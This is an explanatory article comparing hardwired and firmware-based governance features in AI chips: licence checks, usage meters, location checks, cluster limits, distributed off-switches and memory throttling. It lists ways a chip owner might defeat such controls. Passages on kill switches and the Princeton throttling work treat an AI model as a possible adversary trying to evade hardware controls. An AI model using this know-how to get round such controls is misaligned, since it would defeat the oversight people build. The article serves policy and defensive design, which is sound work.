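# Hardwired versus firmware-updatable governance features in AI chips

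## Where a rule can sit in an AI chip, from circuits to firmware

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic of training and running large AI models. The most capable ones work in data centres, thousands at a time, and a handful of companies design and make nearly all of them. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022. But once a chip has left the exporter, officials have no reliable way to learn who holds it, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. This is one reason researchers have proposed governance features, which are mechanisms in or attached to an AI chip that report or limit its use on behalf of someone other than its owner. For instance, a feature might stop the chip when a licence runs out or show which country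 the chip is in.

The designer of a governance feature for an AI chip must choose whether to hardwire its rule or put it in firmware. A hardwired rule is built into the chip's circuits or read-only memory at manufacture. A hostile owner has little to attack, but the rule's author can never correct it. Firmware is the low-level software that runs on a chip's internal controllers, and the maker can replace it after sale. If the rule is in firmware, its author can fix mistakes, but anyone else who gains the power to issue updates can also change it in ways the author did not intend.

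### The layers of a chip

A rule can sit in more than two places in a chip. The deepest is the logic itself. A designer can lay out gates that count down operations and halt the chip at zero, and software cannot override them. If the count is wrong, the maker needs to manufacture a new version of the chip, called a respin, and every chip already in the field keeps the fault.

Mask ROM is read-only memory whose contents are part of the chip's physical layout. Engineers write those contents as ordinary program code, so a mask ROM can hold a more complex rule than a few gates can, but correcting the rule requires changing the hardware. In OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, the ROM contents go into the metal masks that pattern the wafer and, according to OpenTitan's *ROM* page, cannot be changed after that.

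Fuses allow a little more change. A fuse is a one-time-programmable bit that the factory, or later the device itself, can set but nobody can reset. Fuses therefore suit irreversible changes, such as cancelling a key. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* specification provides eight slots for the keys that authorise firmware, and fuses mark each slot as blank, provisioned or revoked. If someone steals a key, the maker can revoke its slot in every device it produces from then on, but this does not protect devices that left the factory before anyone noticed the theft.

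Some read-only code is partly patchable. A familiar example is microcode, a layer inside a processor that translates some instructions into internal steps. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* proposes a similar mechanism for security blocks inside larger chips. Signed patches can replace code in a second ROM at 32 or more places, each 4 to 32 bytes long. For a longer fix, the patch jumps to code stored elsewhere in memory. The chip stores the patches in fuses and must reload them at every reset. The specification presents patching mainly as a way for the factory to avoid a respin, which means revising the chip design and manufacturing it again, and advises against relying on it in the field. Fuse space also limits how many patches a chip can receive.

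The layer above the ROM is signed firmware, which the maker can reissue as often as it likes. Some chips also have settings that can be changed without a firmware update. On Hopper and Blackwell, two generations of Nvidia data-centre chips, software can read and change configuration values through an interface. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* calls these values "knobs", and they include the set-up of NVLink, Nvidia's chip-to-chip connection. A governance feature could likewise store the value of a limit separately from the code that enforces it.

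The outermost layer is the driver, the program on the host computer that lets the operating system use the chip. Whoever administers that computer decides which driver it runs.

| Layer | Who can change it after sale | When | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gates | No one | Only in a new version of the chip | A respin, and chips already sold keep the fault |
| Mask ROM | No one | Only in a new version of the chip | The same, unless the designers left room for patches |
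| Fuses | The maker, or code the maker has signed | Once per bit, in one direction | A wrong bit stays wrong; a spare slot may help |
| Patchable ROM and microcode | The maker, by signed patch | At a restart, within limited space | A patch for a small fault, a respin for a large one |
| Signed firmware | Whoever holds the signing key | With any release | A new release, plus the wait until owners install it |
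| Stored settings | Whoever the firmware authorises | Usually at the next start | A corrected value |
| Driver software | The machine's owner | At any time | A download, which the owner can decline or undo |

### Signatures, secure boot and the part that nothing checks

A rule in firmware is only as secure as the chip's ability to reject unauthorized firmware, which depends on digital signatures. The maker holds a secret signing key and a mathematically linked public key. To sign a release, the maker computes a short fingerprint of the firmware and combines it with the signing key to produce a signature. The chip computes the fingerprint itself and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. Changing even one bit of the firmware changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. The public key can be widely known, but it must be impossible to replace, because an attacker who installed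 their own public key could sign any firmware and the chip would accept it.

Secure boot applies this test at every start, one stage at a time. On a Hopper or Blackwell chip, a small dedicated security processor starts first and runs code from an unchangeable ROM. The driver then gives it the memory location of the next piece of firmware, along with a fingerprint and signature. The security processor checks these and starts that firmware, which in turn checks and loads the program that manages the rest of the chip. The driver therefore delivers the firmware but cannot decide whether it is genuine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the chip runs only firmware Nvidia has signed, and that hardware prevents any alteration between loading and the next reset. These are a vendor's statements about its own product. CNAS considers the protection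 probably too weak against someone with physical access to the chip. This matters for a governance feature because the chip's owner has both physical access and a motive to remove the feature.

A valid signature shows who issued a piece of firmware but not whether it is current, so an old release with a publicly known vulnerability still has a valid signature. Rollback protection addresses this with a counter that can only increase and that blocks firmware older than a set version. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* describes a similar restriction, in which systems on Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later have no supported way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier. Rollback protection also restricts the chip's maker. If a new release contains a faulty rule, the maker has to fix it with a newer release because the old one is blocked.

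Each stage in the chain checks the next, starting with the root of trust, the small part of a chip that all later security checks rely on and that nothing else checks. It has to be unchangeable, or an attacker could replace it, so it has to be right the first time. OpenTitan's patching specification therefore requires the base ROM to be free of bugs, and calls for a simple design to help achieve this. The ROM does some set-up, checks the next stage and hands over control. Freedom from bugs is a design goal, and the specification doesn't prove that a given ROM meets it.

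Every updatable chip therefore contains a hardwired part, so the design choice is where to draw the line between silicon and firmware. Governance also depends on the line between the maker's code and the owner's. In OpenTitan, the "Silicon Creator", whose keys go into the device at manufacture, signs the first updatable stage and never changes. The "Silicon Owner" signs everything after that stage, and can be a different party each time the device changes hands. This protects a new owner from what the previous owner left on the device, but it also means that an owner could remove a governance feature placed in the owner's stages. A rule meant to bind the owner has to sit in the creator's part, whether hardwired or updatable.

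### What the rules would do, and how ready they are

Proposals for governance features fall into about five kinds. One is a licence check, which makes the chip's operation depend on a signed permission that expires. Most licence-check designs use offline licensing, in which the chip needs a new licence periodically but no network connection. Intel already sells licences that unlock features of its processors, under the name Intel On Demand.

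A usage meter measures how much work a chip does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible measures, including clock cycles, arithmetic operations, energy and data moved to memory. Clock cycles are easy to track and are a reasonable proxy for training effort. Metering several quantities at once would give regulators other measures to use if the inputs that matter to AI development change.

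A location check sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from a server at a known place. The server sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its unique key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, for example, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Using several servers narrows the region.

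Cluster limits restrict how chips can be linked, because training a leading model takes many chips with fast links between them. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish two versions. A fixed set assigns each chip to a particular group and allows only slow connections outside it. An adjustable cap lets chips authenticate one another up to a maximum number, which a trusted body such as a regulator can later raise or lower. Large clusters regularly lose chips, which is a problem for a fixed set because the replacements were not in the original group.

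The remaining kind is reporting, in which the chip produces signed statements about itself or its work, such as which firmware it started with or how much computation it did. Reporting the firmware is called attestation.

The choice of layer matters far more for a cluster limit than for a plain location check, because more of the rule has to be in the chip. For a location check, the chip needs a protected key and the ability to respond, while the list of forbidden countries can stay on a server where officials can edit it quickly. A cluster limit has to be enforceable inside the machine, so the machine must hold the number itself, or at least a means of accepting a new one.

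*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies twenty mechanisms and grades how close each is to working: currently deployable, near-term (needs engineering but no fundamental research), requires R&D (plausible but without a working prototype) or speculative. The grades are one author's reading of published work, without backing from a panel of engineers. Where sources disagreed, Ansari adopted the more cautious view.

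Ansari's top grade includes cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection and export controls, but nothing that puts a rule inside a chip. Among the features that would, the location check ranks highest. Ansari grades a software version as near-term, and a version whose hardware must itself resist tampering as requiring R&D. Earlier researchers estimated that the software version would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Signed reporting is graded near-term if it relies on security features that chips already have, but as requiring R&D if it must withstand a state with the chip in its laboratory. Licence checks enforced by hardware also require R&D.

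The usage meter does too, even though Nvidia's H100 (a Hopper chip) already counts its own operations and memory traffic. Ansari argues that those counters exist for debugging and are accessible to firmware, so they provide poor evidence against the chip's owner. CNAS is more hopeful about the same circuits, noting that much of the hardware for metering is already in place. Both can be right, because the existing circuits handle the easier task of counting, but the count still has to be protected.

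Cluster limits fare worst. Limits imposed from outside the chip are near-term, but limits built into it are speculative. No such chip exists, and Ansari found no published analysis of what bandwidth cap would block frontier training while still allowing other heavy computing. CNAS had listed the same mechanism among its three leading examples sixteen months earlier.

The location check, signed reporting and cluster limits each get two grades, and the lower grade always goes to the version that is built deeper into the silicon or has to withstand a stronger attacker. This favours firmware for anything wanted soon, but the versions available soon are also the ones a determined owner has the best chance of defeating.

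### One rule in three places

O'Gara and colleagues break the rule "halt without a valid licence" into a licence, a meter and a throttling action. The licence is a small signed file that identifies one chip, carries a higher serial number than the previous licence and allows a certain amount of work. The meter deducts the chip's work from that allowance. When nothing is left, the throttling action stops or slows the chip.

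Suppose first that all of this is in circuits, with the licence issuer's public key in mask ROM. Ansari describes one such design, in which each checking block takes about 40,000 transistors and a chip carries thousands of blocks. Together they use a small fraction of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. The issuer can still change how much work a chip may do, because each licence specifies the amount, so a regulator who wants tighter control can issue smaller licences. The issuer cannot change the definition of work, the signature method, the key, or what happens when the allowance runs out. If someone steals the issuer's signing key, every chip of that generation will accept forged licences for the rest of its working life. If the meter runs fast, customers lose the use of their chips early, and the issuer can only compensate by issuing larger licences.

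The same check can instead sit in signed firmware on the security processor. One release can then replace the meter, retire the stolen key or reduce the penalty from a full stop to a slowdown, even on chips that have been running for years. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggests starting this way, with a firmware update that ties exported chips to the terms of their export licences. But whoever holds the firmware signing key can delete the rule as easily as amend it. Rollback protection is also essential, because otherwise the owner could return to a release from before the rule existed. And an owner who prefers the old version has no reason to install a new one unless something compels them to. To force updates, CNAS proposes a security module that blocks the chip when its firmware is out of date, so that the licence check and the update mechanism support each other.

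A check in the driver is the cheapest to write and the quickest to change, but it runs on a computer the owner controls, and the owner can remove it by replacing the driver. O'Gara and colleagues reach a similar view of cluster-management software, which they consider the easiest option if the operator is friendly but doubtful otherwise. A driver can carry licences to the chip and display warnings, but it is a bad place to make the decision to halt.

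### Years for a chip, months for a rule

Where a rule sits matters mainly because chips are slow to replace and rules can change quickly. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and 4 years to build adequately secure governance hardware. The same report, as Ansari cites it, allows a further 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. According to Ansari, nobody had fabricated either of the two most detailed hardware designs as of April 2026. O'Gara and colleagues assume that each chip stays in service for about 3 years and that buyers move to a new generation every 2 years.

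Export rules change faster than chips are developed and replaced. The United States revised its October 2022 export controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024, at intervals of 12 and 14 months. If designers settled a rule when work on a chip began, and the chip then took 18 months to 4 years to develop and was used for 3 years, the rule would be between four and a half and seven years old when the chip was retired. At the pace of those export controls, the rules would be revised four to six times over that period.

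A rule can also be revoked before a chip that enforces it is ready. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any AI system whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, and the next administration revoked it fifteen months later, in January 2025. A designer who began building that threshold into a chip's circuits on the day of the order would have needed at least 18 months, by CNAS's most optimistic estimate.

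## The case for fixing the mechanism in silicon

The argument for silicon begins with the attacker, who may be the chip's owner. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that refineries and chemical plants already have emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. A refinery's operator wants that system to work, but an AI chip's owner may want its governance feature to fail, and someone who has stolen or smuggled chips certainly does. Either can open the chips up and practise attacks on spares for as long as they like.

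Firmware protection relies on a few critical parts of the chip, such as the security processor and the ROM it starts from. An owner who defeats one of them can remove every rule that depends on it. James Petrie proposed a firmware off-switch in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), but later warned that sophisticated physical attacks could target such single points of failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes his alternative in detail, which is to spread the off-switch across the whole chip.

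Some people in the industry have a different adversary in mind, the AI model itself. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told a conference in September 2025 that much safety work is in software, on the assumption that the hardware is secure and that someone can pull the plug. "It has to be built into the hardware," he said, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models* (Gülen, 2025) adds that Ho wanted engineers to rethink safety and networking from the silicon up. His remarks support moving controls out of ordinary software, but they don't settle whether a control should be in a chip's circuits or in its signed firmware. Those two options differ more in how well they resist a hostile owner.

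### Thousands of small switches

Petrie's design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the circuits that do the chip's normal work. Each block is a deadman's switch, which stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet, but the authority can still stop sending permission.

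Every block starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a random number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner sends to the authority. If the authority approves, it signs a licence valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance. It subtracts one for each operation and stops at zero until another licence arrives.

The nonce stops an owner from using the same licence twice. Petrie makes it 128 bits long, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. He assumes 36 trillion earlier licences, which is what a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use in five years at two licences per block per day. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

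Each block also does a small job that the chip needs to work, such as adding numbers, or routing data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Petrie places the transistors for this job right beside the ones that enforce the licence, so anyone altering the enforcement risks breaking the chip. A few broken blocks are enough to make a computation faulty, so an attacker has to bypass the enforcement in most or all of the blocks without damaging their normal logic.

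An attacker here has to succeed thousands of times on one chip and then start again on the next, whereas in security a single success is often enough. Firmware still carries nonces out of the chip and licences back in, but it needs no special protection. If it alters a licence, the signature check fails, and if it loses one, the allowance runs down.

Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with about $1 billion to spend from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation. An attack that takes weeks of laboratory work per chip would be no use to such a project. He considers a state with access to the chips a harder case. Ansari thinks a state's laboratories could alter the circuits of individual chips, but that altering thousands would be economically implausible even for them.

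Ansari worries more about a state that plants a backdoor during design or manufacture. Thousands of blocks would help little against that, because the factory would copy the backdoor into all of them. Petrie's answer is to audit the final design, then take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with it. Ansari also notes that the blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof enclosure around them.

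### The transistor budget

The blocks are cheap in area, at least on Petrie's estimate. The largest part of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, using a standard method called ECDSA, which is based on the mathematics of elliptic curves. Petrie puts this circuit at under 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that is 36,000 transistors, and he allows 40,000 for the whole block. The random number generator needs only about 70. For 10,000 blocks on a chip the size of Nvidia's H100, the share is

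10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5% of the transistors.

The gate count is optimistic, however. It comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, in which Erich Wenger and Michael Hutter describe a processor that takes up the area of 8,958 gates but works with 163-bit numbers. Keys of that length offer about 80 bits of security, meaning that an attacker needs roughly 2⁸⁰ steps to break one, while a 256-bit key offers about 128 bits. The American standards institute NIST intends to deprecate signature schemes even at 112 bits, so a chip designer would want a longer key than the estimate assumes, and therefore a larger circuit.

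Ansari also considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget, because a real block would need extra circuitry to resist physical attack. Part of that circuitry prevents secrets from leaking, which matters less here because Petrie's main block stores none. But every block would still need protection against induced faults, which are errors an attacker causes to make a check go wrong.

If all this made each block ten times larger, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of the chip, which a manufacturer would certainly notice, but 1,000 blocks would still take up only 0.5%. The design can therefore tolerate a large error in the estimate if it uses fewer blocks. Checking a signature is also fast enough. It takes about two runs of the main operation, each of which needs 285,000 clock cycles on Wenger and Hutter's processor. At a billion cycles per second, the check would take less than a millisecond, for a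 licence that might arrive once a day.

Other drawbacks are harder to estimate. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout, and that the leading chip designers would have to do much of the work. The nonces also have to leave the data centre, which may worry operators who keep their machines offline to prevent leaks. Petrie puts this traffic at about 10 kilobytes. At 16 bytes per nonce, that is enough for around 600 blocks, while 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes.

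These figures all describe a design on paper. Petrie offers an architecture, an area estimate and an analysis of attacks, but no test chip. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described operating licences for chips as a proposal.

### A fixed key and an adjustable policy

Petrie puts the authority's public key in mask ROM, so the factory doesn't have to write it into fuses after making the chip. During that step, someone could write the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. An attacker who takes the chip apart and reads the key gains nothing, since the key is public.

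Theft of the matching private key is a much greater worry, so Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use it. He also suggests giving each batch of chips a different key, to limit the damage from a theft. That would be difficult with mask ROM, because every new key would require a change to the masks that pattern the chip. A manufacturer might accept that once or twice in a product's life, but probably not for every shipment. Losing the private key would be as serious as having it stolen, because the chips would stop permanently if every copy were destroyed. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

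The policy can still change after the mechanism is fixed in silicon. The blocks contain no list of banned countries and no limit on the size of a training run. The authority decides who gets licences and on what conditions, and it can change these decisions without modifying the chips. It could refuse licences for chips reported stolen, or demand an inspection before each renewal. It could also let several governments decide together. A fixed cluster limit lacks this flexibility because the number itself is in the chip.

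In the main design, though, the authority learns very little about the chips it licenses. A nonce is a random number, and a block that holds no secrets cannot prove which chip the nonce came from. The authority can limit the total amount of work it licenses, but to license one chip and refuse another it needs a separate way to identify them, such as the attestation keys that some AI chips already have. It would also need a location check to enforce a location rule.

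The deadman's switch also makes honest customers dependent on the authority. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so a chip can keep running if communications fail, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. But the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A data centre that loses power and its connection in the same storm would need new licences for every block before it could restart.

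### What stays frozen

The signature algorithm, like the key, cannot be changed. This matters because a sufficiently large quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the public one. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that breaking a 256-bit key would take fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic hardware units of a quantum computer. An earlier estimate, for a different type of machine, was about 9 million. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that current machines have between a few hundred and a few thousand qubits, and that estimates of the number needed have fallen quickly.

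NIST's draft guidance of November 2024 covers devices whose signature check cannot be updated after manufacture. If such a device might still be in use when quantum computers can break current signatures, NIST advises designing it for quantum-resistant signatures from the start. *NIST, NCCoE, NSA*, a summary of the American timetable by the Italian research institute FBK, lists all ECDSA as disallowed after 2035. Based on CNAS's estimate of development time, a chip whose design began in late 2026 would reach the market between 2028 and 2030. After three years of service, it would retire by about 2034, just before the deadline. But an owner who cannot legally buy new chips has a good reason to keep the old ones running longer.

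The unit of measurement is also fixed. Each block counts its own operations, such as additions or routed packets. The count does not distinguish training a new model from everyday use of an existing one, and it does not cover activity on other chips. If a regulator later decided that the danger lay in long training runs across many chips, the authority could issue fewer licences to customers it suspected of such runs, but it could not make the blocks measure them. Petrie suggests that later versions might issue licences for particular models or approved workloads, which would require new blocks in new chips.

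Finally, the response is all or nothing. Smaller licences reduce a chip's average output, but the chip still runs at full speed until its allowance is gone and then stops. Ansari describes a gentler licensing scheme from the research organisation RAND, in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its computing performance, but that scheme also has only two settings.

### Slowing a chip by degrees

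In July 2026, a group at Princeton University proposed hardware that could slow an AI model without shutting it down. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) treat the model as a possible adversary and look for controls that it cannot reach from software. They consider a full shutdown too blunt because it stops everything else on the chip and because people may not be certain that the model is dangerous. A slowdown would give them time to investigate.

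Ma and Forzani's design restricts the chip's memory system and leaves its arithmetic circuits alone. An AI chip spends much of its time moving data and depends on fast on-chip memory to supply those circuits. They selected four controls, which they call knobs. Three act on the L2 cache, a pool of fast memory that the whole chip shares. One shrinks the cache, another delays each request to it, and the third limits how often it can reply. The fourth knob limits access to the smaller memory inside each processing core. All four adapt mechanisms that chip designers already know well, which should make them easier to build and check.

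The group tested these knobs in Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a graphics processor cycle by cycle, set up to resemble Nvidia's A100 data-centre chip. They ran calculations of the same dimensions as those in the language models DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. A language model first processes the user's prompt in one large batch, then produces its answer piece by piece. The group measured these stages separately because they strain the memory in different ways. The results below are for the strongest setting of each knob, which leaves one-eighth of the normal resource or multiplies the delay by eight. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

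| Knob | Performance lost on the prompt | Performance lost on the answer | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Slower L2 requests | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer L2 replies | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Less access to core memory | 63% | 17% | None |

No single knob slows both stages severely, so a controller would need to combine knobs. But most pairs slow the chip by less than their separate effects would suggest, because once one part of the memory system is the bottleneck, restricting another part makes less difference.

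The hardware switches between levels in one clock cycle, but the workload takes longer to slow down. With restricted access to core memory, performance settled after about 5,000 cycles. With a smaller cache it took about 80,000, because data already in the cache remained usable until newer data replaced it. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles take roughly 57 microseconds (the paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently an error). Either delay is short compared with a typical AI task.

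Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models, in areas such as scientific computing and graphics. The knobs slowed all but one of these much less than they slowed the AI calculations. The exception was a physics-style calculation that, like the AI calculations, relies heavily on core memory. Switching off processing cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

These results on the cost and precision of throttling are encouraging, but they come from a simulation of one older chip. The group used a real A100 only to help choose representative calculations. They tested models answering prompts but did not test training, which is the main thing many governance proposals are meant to limit. They expect the knobs to work on newer chips because those also depend on memory, but they say the exact effects may change.

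A larger gap is that Ma and Forzani assume an adversary with physical access to the chip cannot alter its circuits. Petrie does not assume this, which is why his design has thousands of blocks. The Princeton group also leaves open how anyone would detect a dangerous model. One option they discuss is a signed command from a trusted authority. The signature prevents an attacker from forging the command, but the owner could still block it.

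A designer could address that last problem by combining the two proposals, so that the chip slows down when its licence expires, without needing a signal from outside. The slowdown circuits would then need the same protection against tampering as the licence check. An owner with many chips could still offset some of the slowdown. If each chip loses 80% of its performance, five slowed chips can do roughly the work of one at full speed, provided the work divides easily.

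### Redundancy as a substitute for repair

The obvious objection to fixed silicon is that designers cannot anticipate every flaw, and a flaw in silicon is permanent. Having thousands of blocks does not answer this objection if the blocks are identical, because they all share the same flaws, and an attacker who finds one can exploit it in every block.

Petrie proposes building several different kinds of block into the same chip. Each kind controls an essential part of the chip's work, so an attacker who defeats one kind must still defeat the others. He suggests giving the blocks different physical layouts and signature algorithms, including quantum-resistant ones. He also sketches three alternatives that each do without something the main block relies on.

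One design omits the random number generator, whose quality is difficult to verify. It creates a nonce from the block's identity and a counter, and sets a fuse each time it uses a licence. About 2,000 fuses would be enough for daily licences over five years. However, setting a fuse requires a high voltage, and several blocks would probably share its source. This would bring back some of the dependence on a single part that the design is meant to avoid.

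Another design does not use public-key cryptography. The block and the authority share a secret 256-bit key, and the block uses it to check licences with AES, a standard encryption method. NIST considers methods of this type much less vulnerable to quantum computers. However, the chip then contains secrets that an attacker might extract, so Petrie recommends giving each block a different key to ensure that extracting one key would unlock only one block.

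The last one uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the authority a copy. Each nonce selects 50 of those bits, and a valid licence must contain their correct values. From about 100 licences over five years, the owner would learn at most half of the secret. They would then have to guess around 25 of the 50 bits for a new licence. Trying all 34 million or so possibilities at one per second would take about a year. This is much weaker than a signature, but it would still work if someone found a fundamental weakness in the cryptography.

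To illustrate how much this variety could help, suppose a chip has three kinds of block, each with a 10% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker bypass it. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three kinds can be bypassed is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The real chance would be higher, because the same engineers might make the same mistake in every kind. Shared parts and a compromised factory would also make the failures less independent. Still, an attacker would need to find several flaws where one might have been enough, which is an advantage for a chip that nobody can patch.

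Using more kinds of block makes the off-switch harder to bypass, but it also makes the chip more likely to stop legitimate work by mistake. The chip works only if every kind of block works, so a fault in any one of them can disable it. If there are three kinds, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly stopping the chip, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Petrie recognises that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use. He expects manufacturers to control that risk with the techniques they already use for the other ready-made circuit designs in a chip. Those techniques catch most faults before production, though processors have gone on sale with defects. Larger licences can make up for a block that counts too fast, but if a block rejects valid licences, the chip has to be replaced.

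## The case for delivering the mechanism in firmware

If a licence check in firmware starts rejecting valid licences, the chipmaker can issue a corrected version and customers can keep their chips. Firmware can also be ready within months and can add a governance feature to chips that customers already own, neither of which is possible with new silicon. Petrie, who later designed the off-switch made of thousands of circuits, began with firmware for these reasons.

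The chips already sold matter because many have been smuggled. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Smugglers have no reason to install an update that restricts their chips, so firmware would probably do little about those. It could do more about chips that still have lawful owners but might be diverted later.

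### A licence check written in code

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* describes the simplest form of offline licensing that Petrie thought a chipmaker could deliver quickly. He didn't write it for a particular chip, and he calls it a best guess. As in the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a regulator signs each licence, a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number and sets an allowance. Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles. His example allows 10¹⁵, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use up in just under eight days.

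After secure boot, the firmware looks for a stored licence and tests it in four ways:

- The identity in the licence must match the chip.
- The licence number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
- The allowance must be reasonable, so it cannot be negative, for example.
- The signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

If no licence passes, the chip reports that one is required and does not compute. If one passes, the firmware permanently records its number and adds the allowed cycles to the meter. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. Ideally the chip could store several, so that honest customers would not notice the change from one to the next.

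The record of used licences can be a single number, the highest used so far. If that number is 41, the chip will accept licence 42 but will never accept 41 again. If the owner loads licence 45 first, licences 42, 43 and 44 become useless.

Petrie chose clock cycles as the measure partly because they correspond closely to running time, which is easy to write rules about. A cycle count doesn't show what the chip is computing, but that is acceptable for a scheme that only turns chips on or off. A later firmware release could add a finer measure.

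### What the hardware must already provide

Firmware can enforce this rule only if the chip's hardware provides firmware verification, rollback protection, and permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite. The first two block firmware that has no licence check, and the memory holds the chip's identity and the record of used licences.

Ordinary flash memory is a poor place for that record, because an owner could restore an earlier copy in which a used licence still appears unused. Signing the record would not prevent this, since the earlier copy also has a valid signature. Recording each used licence in fuses would, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. At one fuse per licence, 100 fuses would last about two years with eight-day licences, while O'Gara and colleagues assume that a chip stays in service for about three years. Restarts would use up the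 fuses faster, because a chip that loses power loses the rest of its allowance and needs a new licence.

The regulator could save fuses by issuing longer licences, but chips would then keep running for longer after it withdrew permission. Petrie's alternative needs no record because the chip, as in his later silicon design, generates a new random request at every start for the regulator to sign. The owner must therefore contact the regulator each time.

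Petrie looked for the three features in public documents about Nvidia's H100. A product brief for one version, the H100 NVL, describes secure boot with code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. Rollback protection needs protected memory to store the oldest permitted firmware version, so Petrie concluded that the H100 seems to have everything the scheme requires. The inference is reasonable but rests on a short passage in the vendor's own brief. Petrie also could not tell how much of the protected memory was free to record licences.

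He lists several ways an owner might try to avoid the check and a countermeasure for each. Most of the countermeasures depend on something outside the licensing code.

| What an owner might try | Countermeasure | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Return to firmware that has no licence check | Raise the rollback counter when the check is first installed | Proof that the counter has really gone up |
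| Use one licence on many chips | Name a single chip in each licence | A chip identity that is very hard to change |
| Interfere with the usage meter | Compare several meters and cancel the allowance if they disagree | Meters that are hard to alter together |
| Save up licences for later | Issue new licences only after the chip attests that it has used the old ones | Attestation that covers licence use |
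| Forge licences with a stolen regulator's key | Require several regulators to sign each licence | Keys held by separate organisations |

The chips do not need a constant connection to the regulator. The owner of an offline data centre could collect the chips' identities and submit them by email or through a website. Petrie thinks the regulator should decide who gets a licence, because a chipmaker might approve doubtful customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them. The chipmaker could still distribute the approved licences from its own servers.

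### Months to build, and easier to correct

Petrie estimates that a chipmaker could build a proof of concept in 3 months and a more robust version in 6, and that the scheme could be in use within a year. He calls the development times rough because they depend on unpublished details of the chips. He is optimistic partly because Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards in 2021. He thinks a licence check is probably simpler than that restriction, because it doesn't have to recognise what kind of work the chip is doing. But operating licences for AI chips are still only a proposal, so his estimates are untested.

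Even if the work took three times as long as Petrie expects, the robust version would be ready in 18 months, which is CNAS's most optimistic estimate for secure governance hardware. New hardware would then have to replace the old chips, while firmware could be installed on them directly. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to update, or that owners could be offered easier approval of future purchases in return.

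The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so a new release can replace the key as well as correct the licence check. But this makes the regulator dependent on the chipmaker, whose signing key protects all of the firmware.

Firmware reduces the need to get everything right the first time, but rollback protection can't keep a flawed release off every chip. Suppose version 5 of the firmware contains a flaw and version 6 fixes it. A chip that has moved to version 6 will reject version 5. But a chip still on version 4 will accept it, because it is newer and has a valid signature. Its owner can therefore install the flawed version long after the chipmaker has fixed it. Petrie proposes testing every release thoroughly before signing it and paying outside researchers who find flaws.

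Physical attacks are the larger weakness, and Petrie acknowledges it. An owner might interfere with the wires to the usage meter, for example, or disable the part that halts the chip. He argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This makes the scheme more useful against a smuggler who wants a working data centre than against a state laboratory with a few chips. Inspectors could also look for signs of tampering during surprise visits, and makers could put future chips in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it.

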